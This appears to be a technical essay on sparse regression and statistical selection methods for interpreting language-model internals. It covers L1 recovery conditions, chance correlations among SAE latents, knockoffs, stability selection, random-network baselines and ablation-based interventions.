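
The network, the prompts and the predictions are the same in both rows. Only the L1 penalty for using C alone changes, from 1.414 to 2.828, while the penalty for using A and B stays at 2. The L0 penalty ignores the size of the coefficients, so it still selects C alone.

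The smaller column would give the wrong answer if the network had used C alone, because the L1 fit would still use A and B. The two explanations tie when C has length 0.707. The researcher decides between them by choosing a unit that makes C longer or shorter than that, usually without noticing.

*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows with real data that rescaling features differently can change which ones the Lasso selects. Larsson and Wallin ran the Lasso on four public datasets after rescaling the features in two standard ways. One method subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the other divides each feature by its largest absolute value. The first five features to enter the model differed between the two methods. In triazines, a dataset on chemical compounds, the five features with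 the largest coefficients under the first method all had coefficients of zero under the second.

They also derived how the penalty treats features that are either on or off. In the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated and there is no noise, the Lasso keeps a feature only if

|β| n(q − q²) / c > λ

where β is its true effect, q is the share of samples in which it is on, c is the number by which the researcher divides its column, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without rescaling (c = 1), a feature that is on in 1% of samples needs an effect about 25 times as large as one that is on in half of them. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this factor to about five. Dividing by the variance removes it, but Larsson and Wallin found that the estimates then become noisier.

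SAE latents are mostly off, so a regression on them may well be biased against the rarer ones. They also have no natural unit, because the scale of a dictionary's directions is arbitrary. Halving the length of a latent's direction doubles its activation, which halves the coefficient needed for the same effect.

### When the L1 fit is the true one

The null space property gives an exact answer when there is no noise. Let S be the set of features that the true mechanism uses. Van den Berg and Friedlander (2009), in *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements*, cite the theorem that L1 recovers every coefficient vector supported on S if and only if every non-zero vector v in the null space satisfies

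Σ |v_j| over j in S < Σ |v_j| over j not in S

This inequality is enough because, when it holds, every rival β + v has a larger L1 total than the true β. Outside S, β is zero, so adding v raises the total by the whole right-hand side. Inside S, adding v lowers the total by at most the left-hand side, which is smaller.

In the example, every null space vector is a multiple of (1, 1, −1.414). For the set {A, B}, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.414, so the condition fails. Halving column C changes the vector to (1, 1, −2.828), and the condition holds. For the set {C}, the condition holds with the original column and fails with the halved one. Since the inequality cannot hold for both sets, no choice of units makes L1 reliable for both explanations.

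A researcher doesn't know S in advance, so wants a guarantee that covers every small set. A matrix has the null space property of order s if the inequality holds for every set of at most s features. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) states that L1 then recovers every mechanism with at most s features, and that no weaker condition is enough. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that one can derive recovery guarantees this way for matrices with independent normal entries. No such guarantee applies to activations and ablation results.

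If the inequality fails, L1 fails for some coefficients on that set, but not necessarily all. Van den Berg and Friedlander explain that, for a given set of features, success depends only on the signs of the coefficients. If A promoted the behaviour and B suppressed it, with true coefficients (1, −1, 0), L1 would recover them even with C at its original length. This is because C overlaps equally with A and B, so it can substitute for their sum but not their difference.

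The restricted isometry property limits how much X can stretch or shrink sparse vectors. It is sufficient but not necessary for recovery, and Lu gives a stricter condition for L1 than for L0. If the constant δ for vectors with up to 2s non-zero entries is below 1, an exact fit with s features is the unique sparsest one. If δ is below about 0.49, a stronger form of the null space property holds, which makes L1 reliable as well. In the example with columns of length 1, δ for vectors with two non-zero entries is 0.707, which is low enough for L0 but too high for Lu's L1 guarantee. L1 still recovers every mechanism that uses only one of the three features, because the null space property of order 1 holds.

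### The Lasso and the irrepresentable condition

With noisy data, an exact fit would reproduce the noise too. The Lasso therefore minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

where the first term is the squared error, ‖β‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and a larger λ gives a sparser result. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, describe the condition under which the Lasso finds the right features. Let K be the set of true features and X_K the matrix of their columns. The irrepresentable condition requires that, for every other column x_j,

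| x_jᵀ X_K (X_Kᵀ X_K)⁻¹ sign(β_K) | < 1

where sign(β_K) lists the signs of the true coefficients as +1 or −1. The formula is simpler than it looks. One approximates the irrelevant column x_j as well as possible by a weighted sum of the true columns, flips the sign of each weight whose true coefficient is negative, and adds the weights up. If the total reaches 1 in absolute value, x_j is too good a substitute for the true features.

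In the example, C equals 0.707 times A plus 0.707 times B, and both true coefficients are positive. The weights sum to 1.414, so the condition fails. With the halved column, the weights are 0.354 each and sum to 0.707, so the condition holds.

According to earlier results that Meinshausen and Yu cite, if the condition fails, no choice of λ makes the probability of getting all the signs right approach 1 as the sample grows. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (van de Geer and Bühlmann, 2009) likewise describes the condition as sufficient and "essentially necessary" for selecting the right set of features. Researchers can seldom check it because it depends on the true features and their signs, which the regression is meant to find.

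More samples can make the exact fit unique without repairing this problem. Suppose a third prompt activates C but neither A nor B, so that the columns are

A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529)

and the outputs are (1, 1, 0). There are now as many independent samples as features, and (1, 1, 0) is the only exact fit. But the weights of C on A and B add up to 1.2, so the irrepresentable condition fails. With λ = 0.1, the Lasso gives about (0.93, 0.93, 0.04). The false feature C has entered the model although the data contain no noise at all, because a little of C lets the Lasso shrink A and B at a lower cost in error.

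The result is not a bad one, however. Both true features are present with nearly the right coefficients, and C has a tiny one. Meinshausen and Yu prove that this is typical. They replace the irrepresentable condition with a weaker one, which requires roughly that no small group of columns comes too close to linear dependence. When these groups stay well away from dependence, the sum of squared errors in the coefficients is, with high probability, at most a constant times

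σ² s log(p) / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The important features are then very likely to be among those selected, the number selected is of the same order as s, and the false ones have small coefficients. If the true coefficients are large enough, discarding the small ones recovers the correct set and signs.

This result is useful to a researcher who can accept a shortlist with some false entries, but it has two limits. First, the theorem requires a suitable λ, and calculating it would require knowing the noise level and how close small groups of columns are to dependence. Meinshausen and Yu therefore read their result as showing that some λ works well. Second, their weaker condition fails when a small group of columns is exactly dependent, as in the example with two prompts, or when two latents in a dictionary are duplicates on the chosen prompts.

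Accurate prediction requires weaker conditions than correct selection. Van de Geer and Bühlmann compare the conditions in use and find that the compatibility condition is the least restrictive. It requires that Xβ not be too small for any β with at least as much L1 weight on the true features as on the others. This is enough to bound the prediction error and the total weight on false features, but many false features may still be selected.

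Other penalties avoid some of these problems. The L1 penalty shrinks even large coefficients, so it underestimates strong effects. With unlimited samples, penalties that level off for large coefficients, such as SCAD and MCP, select the right features under milder conditions than the Lasso needs. Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard (2021), in *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design*, compared five estimators, including the Lasso, SCAD and MCP, in more than 28 million fits on simulated data with 500 features, 2 to 16 samples per feature, and 80 patterns of correlation. SCAD did best overall when they paired it with a suitable rule for choosing λ. But every estimator became less accurate once correlations were strong enough relative to the noise and the size of the smallest true coefficient, and the estimators that admitted fewer false features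 tended to miss more true ones. All of these simulations had more samples than features, which is an easier setting than most in interpretability.

### A penalty is a prior

Bayesian statistics gives another way to understand what a penalty does. A researcher starts with a prior, which assigns a probability density to each possible β before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then gives

p(β | y) ∝ p(y | β) × p(β)

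The factor p(y | β) measures how well β explains the data, and p(β) is the prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns their product into a sum. With normally distributed noise, the first term is the squared error up to a constant factor, and the second is a penalty. A normal prior centred on zero gives the L2 penalty, while a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|β_j|/b), gives the L1 penalty. With the Laplace prior, the Lasso estimate is the most probable β given the data.

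All exact fits predict the same outputs, so p(y | β) is the same for each of them. Their relative probabilities therefore depend only on the prior, not on the data. In the three-feature example, a Laplace prior with b = 1 makes C alone about 1.8 times as probable as the truth, since exp(2 − 1.414) = 1.8. Halving the column of C and keeping the same prior makes the truth about 2.3 times as probable as C alone.

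L0 penalties have a similar interpretation. Fan and Lv trace one common version, the Bayesian information criterion, to a prior that gives some probability to coefficients being exactly zero. The criterion subtracts (log n)/2 from the log-likelihood for each feature used, so with 100 samples an extra feature must make the data at least ten times as probable to be included. A Laplace prior, however, gives zero probability to any coefficient being exactly zero. The zeros in a Lasso fit come from reporting only the peak of the posterior distribution. Someone who uses the Lasso is therefore not assuming, in the Bayesian sense, that most candidates have no effect.

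The assumption that a mechanism is sparse can be well founded. If ablation studies of ten similar models each found that a handful of heads mattered for arithmetic, a researcher would have good reason to expect the same of the eleventh. But that evidence comes from the earlier studies, and the penalty only applies it. Without such evidence, a sparse fit reflects the researcher's assumption and cannot confirm it.

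### Testing the assumption of sparsity

Economists have tested this expectation in their own field. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2025) re-examines three published studies, which estimate the effects of legal abortion on crime, of white soldiers' deaths in the Second World War on Black workers' jobs, and of moral values on voting. Each study adjusts for hundreds or thousands of control variables. The original authors assumed that only a few of these matter and used the Lasso or a similar method to select those few.

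All three have more samples than controls, so ordinary least squares (regression without a penalty) also gives a unique answer to compare against. Researchers can code the same information in many equivalent ways. For example, they can record which of 48 states an observation comes from with 47 on-off variables, leaving out any one state as the baseline. Ordinary least squares gives the same estimated effect whichever state they leave out, but a method that relies on sparsity may not.

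Kolesár and colleagues first varied which redundant columns they dropped from the controls. The abortion study alone had about three trillion possible choices, and they sampled from these at random. The table compares the resulting shifts in the estimate with its standard error.

| Study | Samples | Controls | Range of estimates, in standard errors | Outcomes for which a test rejected sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
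| Abortion and crime | 576 | 294 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 2 of 3 |
| War deaths and Black workers' jobs | 4,903 | 2,252 | over 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Moral values and voting | 1,544 to 2,852 | 824 to 1,068 | 0.33 to 0.5 | 3 of 3 |

The large shift in the study of war deaths was partly due to its selection method, which kept controls with high t-statistics. With the Lasso instead, the range of estimates fell to about two thirds of a standard error. Other codings produced larger shifts elsewhere. Some controls were squares and products of other variables, computed after the researchers subtracted a constant. Varying that constant moved the estimates by more than 1.7 standard errors in each case they tried and changed the sign of the effect for two of the three crime outcomes.

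The last column of the table reports two kinds of test. One compares the sparsity-based estimate with the ordinary least squares estimate. If only a few controls matter, both estimates are valid, and they should differ by no more than the sparse method's extra precision allows. The other compares how well the two methods fit the data. If the Lasso has left out only irrelevant controls, its squared error should be only slightly larger than that of least squares. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the original coding, and for five of them in every coding that Kolesár and colleagues tried.

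These results don't show that neural networks lack sparse mechanisms, because social outcomes have many small causes and the study examines the estimate of a single effect, not the list of selected variables. The tests also require more samples than candidates, so they can't be used in most of the cases discussed so far. An ablation study with ten times as many runs as components could run a similar test of whether the Lasso fits much worse than a regression on all components. When candidates outnumber samples, Kolesár and colleagues accept that some restriction is necessary, but they ask researchers to defend it with knowledge of the subject. Among the 50 most-cited papers that used these methods, they found only one that stated how it had coded its controls.

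### Sparse in which variables?

Recoding the variables can turn a sparse explanation into a dense one, because sparsity is a property of the coefficients, which depend on how the variables are coded. Kolesár and colleagues give the example of an outcome that differs only between young and old people. A model with one variable for "older than 40" needs a single coefficient to explain it, while a model with a separate variable for each year of age needs dozens to make the same predictions.

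They also calculated the probability that a sparse description appears by chance. Suppose an outcome depends on only one of p variables, and a random rotation replaces these variables with p mixtures of them. The probability that the outcome is still approximately sparse in the new variables shrinks roughly as p^(−p/4), which is below 10⁻²¹ for 50 variables. Any mechanism can be written with a single coefficient in some rotated set of variables, but it is dense in almost all the others.

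The three-feature example shows this on a small scale. If C is just the researcher's name for 0.707 times the sum of A and B, then "A and B with weight 1 each" and "C with weight 1.414" describe the same computation, and whether it uses one feature or two is a question of notation. If C is instead a separate component that happened to match that sum on two prompts, the descriptions are competing claims about the network. The regression is the same in both cases, but in the second, ablating C could distinguish the two claims.

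For neural networks, the candidate variables can be neurons, attention heads, connections or learned latents. A direction that involves thousands of neurons counts as one latent if the dictionary contains it, but as several latents if the dictionary contains only its parts. A mechanism can therefore use few of a network's latents but many of its neurons. A researcher who assumes sparsity needs a reason to think that the network's computation is sparse in the chosen variables.

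## Features that predict a behaviour by chance or by association

To find the latents behind a behaviour, researchers often collect a few hundred prompts, label each one according to whether the behaviour occurs, and rank all the latents in a dictionary by how well they predict the label. They then interpret the top-ranked latents. Some of these may rank highly by chance, since with tens of thousands of candidates a few will match almost any set of labels. Others predict the label because they respond to something that accompanies the behaviour, such as a characteristic word. A larger sample exposes the chance matches, but a latent that responds to the word will keep predicting the label as long as the word and the behaviour occur together.

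### How large a chance correlation can be

If the label is independent of every latent, its correlation with any single latent over n samples (one prompt each) is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. With 200 prompts the standard deviation is about 0.07, so a correlation of 0.3 would be very surprising for a latent the researcher had picked in advance.

But the researcher looks at the largest of p correlations. The largest of p independent standard normal numbers is about √(2 ln p), so the largest chance correlation is about

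√(2 ln(p) / n)

For 32,768 latents and 200 prompts, this gives 0.32. The formula overestimates slightly at this size, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.30. Around 150 of the unrelated latents would have a correlation above 0.2 in absolute value.

| Candidates p | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 4,096 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 32,768 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

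The largest chance correlation depends much more on the number of prompts than on the number of candidates. Cutting the dictionary from 32,768 latents to 512 lowers this correlation only from 0.32 to 0.25, while using four times as many prompts halves it. Still, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) points out, it approaches 1 if the sample stays fixed and the number of candidates keeps growing.

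The best combination of several features predicts an unrelated outcome even better than the best single feature does. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) derived how strongly the best combination of s features correlates with such an outcome. With n samples and p independent features, n times the squared correlation is approximately the sum of the s largest of p squared standard normal numbers. For the best five of 32,768 latents on 200 prompts, this gives a correlation of about 0.6, but the approximation is rough for so few prompts.

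Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with gene activity in 90 people. They used the Lasso to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. It selected 25 of them, and the predictions from a regression on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed values. This should be compared with the correlation that the best 25 of 47,292 unrelated measurements would achieve. By the formula above, the best single one would reach about 0.49 on its own.

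Latents are mostly zero and often overlap, so the formula is only a rough guide for them. A researcher can estimate the largest chance correlation more accurately by shuffling the labels many times and recording the largest correlation after each shuffle. Shuffling leaves the latents unchanged but breaks any real connection with the labels.

### Freedman's paradox

Selection also distorts tests run afterwards. In the classic demonstration, known as Freedman's paradox, the statistician David Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers in 1983. He treated one column as the outcome and predicted it from the other 50, then dropped the weakest predictors and refitted the regression to the same data.

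Freedman ran this 10 times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times. With all 50 predictors, the regression explained half of the variance in the outcome on average. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that this is expected from pure noise, because the explained share is close to the number of predictors divided by the number of samples. The standard test of the whole regression gave an average p-value of 0.50, as it should for noise. Alexej then kept only the predictors with individual p-values below 0.25, which would be 12 or 13 of them in a typical run. The second regression explained less of the variance, 31%, but its average p-value was 0.011, which most researchers would call significant. This p-value is misleading because the test assumes that the predictors were chosen without looking at the outcome, and these were chosen for their association with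 it.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, found the same problem in the estimated coefficients. They generated 40 samples with 20 predictors unrelated to the outcome and used stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors' coefficients contained the true value of zero only 42% of the time.

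Selection can also inflate estimates of real effects. In another simulation, Lukacs and colleagues gave one predictor a true coefficient of 0.05. When the procedure selected it, the average estimate was 0.168, because such a weak predictor passes the test mainly in samples where its effect appears larger than it is. A top-ranked latent may therefore have a real but much weaker relation to the label than its rank suggests.

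These simulations had at least twice as many samples as predictors. When latents outnumber prompts, the first regression has no unique solution, so researchers usually start by screening latents against the label. It is safest to choose latents on one set of prompts and test them on another. For a latent chosen on 100 prompts and tested on 100 new ones, a typical chance correlation in the test is about 0.1, however many latents were screened. However, each step then has only half of the prompts.

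### Networks with random weights

A latent or a classifier can pass a test on new prompts even if the network has learned nothing about the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this using networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for their number.

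In an AI equivalent, the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and computed each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some components correlated with the sentiment of the sentences at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect these weak correlations to remain significant after a correction. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 32,768 latents and 200 prompts, a latent would then need a correlation of about a third to count as significant.

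In a random network, a simple classifier (a probe) trained on each layer's activations predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the association is real. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn to tell "terrible" from "wonderful" even though the network has learned nothing.

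A comparison with randomised networks, or null networks, addresses this problem. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In one test, the researchers trained probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

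The third test measured how well a linear probe on Pythia-160M, a small language model, could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the last random layer explained about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better, so they had learned something about geography that the embeddings did not supply.

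These comparisons separate what training added from what the input and architecture already provide. The probe's accuracy on sentiment is no evidence that training gave BERT information about sentiment, though BERT may still have that information. The choice of which weights to randomise also matters, because random embeddings would have changed what the Pythia test measured. A layer that outperforms every random copy may still hold information that the network never uses.

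### Knockoffs

A researcher who ranks individual latents needs to know how many of the top ones are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected features that are false. The knockoff method keeps this rate below a chosen level q by comparing each latent with an artificial one that resembles it but has no connection of its own with the label. Enkhbayar applied the method to latents in five steps.

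1. Estimate how the latents vary together, using their means and covariances.
2. Draw a random copy of each latent. The copies must have the same relations to one another, and to the other latents, as the originals do. Swapping any latent with its copy should leave the joint distribution unchanged. The labels play no part in this step.
3. Fit one regression with an L1 penalty to the originals and copies together.
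4. Score each latent by W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the latents with W ≥ t.

A latent that adds no information about the label beyond the other latents is as likely to rank below its copy, giving a negative score, as above it, giving a positive one. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. Unlike shuffling the labels, this method also accounts for overlap between latents. If a latent correlates with the label only because it resembles another latent, its copy resembles that latent equally and is just as likely to rank higher.

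Enkhbayar's experiment on Pythia-70M used 4,096 film-review sentences and cut 32,768 latents to 512. The threshold at q = 0.1 was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. For the ratio in step 5 to stay below 0.1, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, false latents make up at most a tenth of those selected, on average over many such experiments, which would be about 13 of 129. The share can be higher in any single experiment.

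The cut to 512 latents leaves eight sentences per candidate, so the experiment avoids the case where candidates outnumber samples. The cut did not use the labels, so it does not cause Freedman's problem. But it may have removed latents that matter, and *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference* (2016) explains that this biases inference about the full set of variables. The paper therefore limits inference to effects within the reduced set. By that standard, a latent among the 512 can count as a true discovery because it is associated with a better one that the cut removed.

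The guarantee also depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are never negative and often zero. The L1 regression might then favour the originals or the copies for reasons unrelated to sentiment. One check would be to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure, which should then select almost nothing.

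Two of the paper's interpretations go beyond its evidence. It concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal, but the method limits false selections, not omissions, so some of the rejected latents may well be relevant. It also describes the latents with the most negative scores, down to −0.445, as misleading patterns. Irrelevant latents are expected to score below their copies about as often as above them, so chance could explain a few clearly negative scores.

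Even with perfect copies, the guarantee would cover only association with the label. Enkhbayar acknowledges that such an association does not imply that the model uses the selected latent.

### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

Association can mislead even when the sample is large enough to rule out chance. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents of the kind that other researchers had interpreted as representing reasoning. Those researchers had typically looked for latents whose activations differed strongly between step-by-step solutions and other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", and a latent that detects one of these phrases would show the same difference.

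Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written-out reasoning and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each text and compared reasoning text with Pile text using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the largest d for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, using six open-weight models.

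Across the 14 combinations in the main text, the average d of the top 100 latents ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. Even the lowest corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 with the type of text. The dictionary in that case had 65,536 latents, and with 2,000 texts the largest chance correlation would be only about 0.11, so these latents do distinguish the two kinds of text.

The next step was to find the words and short phrases that activated each latent most and insert a few of them into ordinary text. A typical version added three words to a passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). If a latent represented reasoning, the added words should have had little effect on it. Across the 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. The totals for the 14 combinations follow.

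| Effect of the inserted words on the latent | Cohen's d | Share of 1,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by the strongest effect. This makes it easier for a latent to count as sensitive, so the small effects are weak evidence, though the large ones are harder to dismiss.

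The latents in the last row might respond to something subtler than single words. The team took up to 20 of them from each combination, 248 in total, and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini proposed a pattern that a latent might detect, then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent to more than half its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

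None of the 248 latents passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". This is good evidence that these latents do not detect reasoning, but the standard is strict, because a latent can fail on a handful of texts written to defeat it. Such a failure reveals little about how often the latent misfires on ordinary text. Since no latent passed, the results alone cannot show that the procedure would recognise a genuine reasoning latent. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which tests of single latents would miss.

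Ma and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty may itself favour simple cues. Suppose an activation vector has two parts. One is a cue that always has size 1 in the same direction. The other represents the reasoning and also has a typical total size of 1, but it varies from text to text and spreads over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the dictionary contains all 101 directions, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 subtracts 0.2 from the size of each coefficient and sets any smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8, but the reasoning part loses about 99% of its sum of squares because few of its coefficients exceed 0.2. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they present it only as motivation for their tests because real SAE training is more complicated.

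### Stability selection

If chance decided which latents reached the top of a ranking, a slightly different set of prompts should produce a different ranking. Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses this idea to filter features. The researcher runs a selection method such as the Lasso on a random half of the prompts, records the selected features, and repeats this perhaps 100 times with new halves. Only features selected in a large share of the runs, such as 90%, make the final list.

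This helps exclude, for example, a latent whose correlation with the label is 0.30 over 200 prompts entirely by chance. In a random half of those prompts, its correlation will be about 0.30, give or take 0.07. But chance correlations are larger in smaller samples. Among 32,768 unrelated latents, about 50 have correlations above 0.31 in any given sample of 100 prompts. If every run keeps the top 50 latents, this one is among them less than half of the time, well short of 90%.

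Meinshausen and Bühlmann also derived a limit on the expected number of false features in the final list,

k² / ((2π − 1)p)

where k is the average number of features each run selects and π is the required share of runs. For k = 50, π = 0.9 and 32,768 latents, the limit is about 0.1 false features. The proof assumes that every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected, which is not true of latents that overlap with relevant ones to different degrees.

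Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If two latents carry almost the same signal, each may be selected in only about half of the runs, so neither reaches 90% even if one of them is part of the mechanism. The short list can also consist entirely of cues. For example, a latent that detects "wait" would be among the most consistently selected in any comparison of reasoning with other text.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) used a related check in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, where they looked for latents related to qualities of text such as civility in public comments at council meetings. They kept the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Because the coefficients depend on how many latents enter the regression, they repeated it with the top 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256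 latents and ranked each latent by its median position. This shows whether a latent's rank depends on the number of competitors, but it does not test for chance, which requires varying the prompts. They treat the selected latents as hypotheses for later experiments, and such a ranking can support little more than that.

### Reporting every small model that fits

All the methods so far produce a single list of features. The statisticians David Cox and Heather Battey proposed in 2017 to report every small model that fits the data adequately. In her lecture slides *Large numbers of explanatory variables*, Battey (2019) calls this set of models a confidence set and contrasts the approach with the Lasso, which returns one model. In a paper with the same title, Battey and Cox (2018) describe the intended setting as one with few individuals, many candidate variables and only a few real effects.

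The procedure first reduces the number of candidates. A researcher with 1,000 candidates can arrange them at random in a 10 × 10 × 10 cube and fit a small regression to each of the 300 lines of ten. Each candidate appears in three regressions, each time with nine different candidates, and is kept if it looks important in at least two. The researcher then arranges the remaining candidates in a square and repeats the process. When a few dozen or fewer remain, the researcher tests every small subset against the model that contains all of them, and reports each subset that does not fit significantly worse.

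If the true features all survive the reduction, a test at the 1% level should keep the true model on the list in about 99% of studies. But the reduction uses the outcome to choose features, as in Freedman's simulation. *Cox reduction and confidence sets of models* (2023) explains that it may drop a true feature whose correlation is weak in the sample, or keep an irrelevant one that is strongly correlated by chance. Losing a true feature is worse, because an extra false one mainly makes the list longer. Splitting the sample and repeating the random arrangement make false features less likely to survive.

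In the earlier three-feature example with outputs of (1, 2), the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C all fit exactly. A method that returns one model would omit two of these pairs, while a confidence set would report all three. The researcher would then see that no feature appears in every model, so the data do not require any particular one. Averaging the models, which Lukacs and colleagues recommend as protection against false effects, would hide this disagreement. The equal-weight average here is (0, 1, 1.41), which gives A zero weight even though A belongs to two of the pairs.

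A feature that appears in every model on the list has stronger support, but only relative to the candidates that were kept. If a better feature was never in the dictionary, or was removed earlier, every model on the list may use the same substitute for it. The list can also become too long to read. If a mechanism has five latents and each has three near-duplicates, 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations fit about equally well. Reporting the groups of interchangeable latents is then more useful than reporting each combination.

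The models on the list predict the label about equally well. This could be due to underdetermination, which new prompts could reduce, or to causal redundancy, in which case more than one of the models belongs in the explanation. To tell which, a researcher has to change the latents and observe what the network does.

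## Interventions as additional samples

Researchers can stop a neural network's computation at any point, change any number in it and let it continue, as often as their compute allows. Geneticists can't rerun a patient's life with one gene switched off. Samples therefore need not be as scarce in interpretability as in genetics. Interventions largely resolve underdetermination, because they add rows to the design matrix that no prompt would produce. But every run uses compute, and it measures how the network responds to a particular disturbance, which can differ from how it normally works.

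### Why an accurate predictor may not be a cause

In the earlier refusal example, a latent may predict refusal perfectly without causing it, because an early layer that detects harmful requests drives both. The refusal mechanism might instead write to the latent as a side effect, with nothing later reading it. Or the latent might track a word such as "explosive" that most of the harmful prompts happen to contain.

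In the first case, let U be the early detector and D the latent. Both are 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the refusal score is 2U. The columns for U and D are identical, so weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit exactly. More prompts cannot distinguish them, because the network always computes D from U. If the researcher sets D to 0 on a harmful prompt and changes nothing else, the run adds the row (1, 0) with a score of 2, and only the weights (2, 0) still fit.

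If U were not among the candidates, D alone would fit every ordinary prompt with a weight of 2. That fit would fail under the intervention, where D is 0 but the score is still 2, so an intervention can reveal that a candidate is missing. An intervention can also identify a latent that is only a side effect or a proxy, because changing the latent leaves the refusal score the same. An easier test for a proxy is to insert the word into harmless text.

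*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network, together with a distribution of inputs, as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each computed from certain others. An intervention replaces one of these computations with a fixed value. Researchers can read which variables depend on which from the network's architecture, whereas in most sciences they have to infer this. They still have to find out which of the many connections matter for a given behaviour.

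Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing some activations changes refusal, this shows an effect only under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that those activations are the only refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal). A negative result doesn't show that a component plays no role, since another pathway may compensate when it is missing.

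### Random masks as a designed regression

A researcher can switch off a random set of components in each run instead of testing them one at a time. A mask lists which components are on and off. Suppose each of 1,000 components is off with probability one half, independently of the others, and the design matrix records +1 for on and −1 for off. (Recording 1 and 0 instead gives an equivalent regression if it includes a constant term.) Over 200 runs, the correlation between two columns is typically about 0.07, and the largest among all 499,500 pairs is only about a third. In contrast, latents recorded on ordinary prompts can have correlations close to 1.

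Random masks also let each coefficient estimate a causal effect. A random number generator decides which components are off, so nothing in the prompt or the network can influence both the mask and the output. If on and off are coded as +1 and −1, the coefficient estimates half the average change in the output when that component is switched on. If they are coded as 1 and 0, it estimates the full change.

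With nearly uncorrelated columns, the recovery conditions for the L1 penalty are much easier to meet. The number of runs needed is then proportional to s ln(p/s). For 10 active components among 1,000, this is

10 × ln(1,000/10) ≈ 46

up to a constant that depends on the noise and the method. The Lasso threshold mentioned earlier, 2s ln(p − s), gives 138 runs, although it was derived for normally distributed entries. Testing each component separately takes 1,000 runs. It also uses each run less efficiently, because a run with one component off is informative about that component only, while a run with a random half off contributes to every coefficient.

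These figures assume that effects are additive. If pairs of components can have joint effects, there are another 499,500 candidates, and triples add about 166 million. The number of runs grows slowly, since the value rises only from 46 to about 108 when finding 10 active pairs among 499,500. The search is harder, because an ordinary Lasso would need a column for every pair.

### Regressions on ablations in practice

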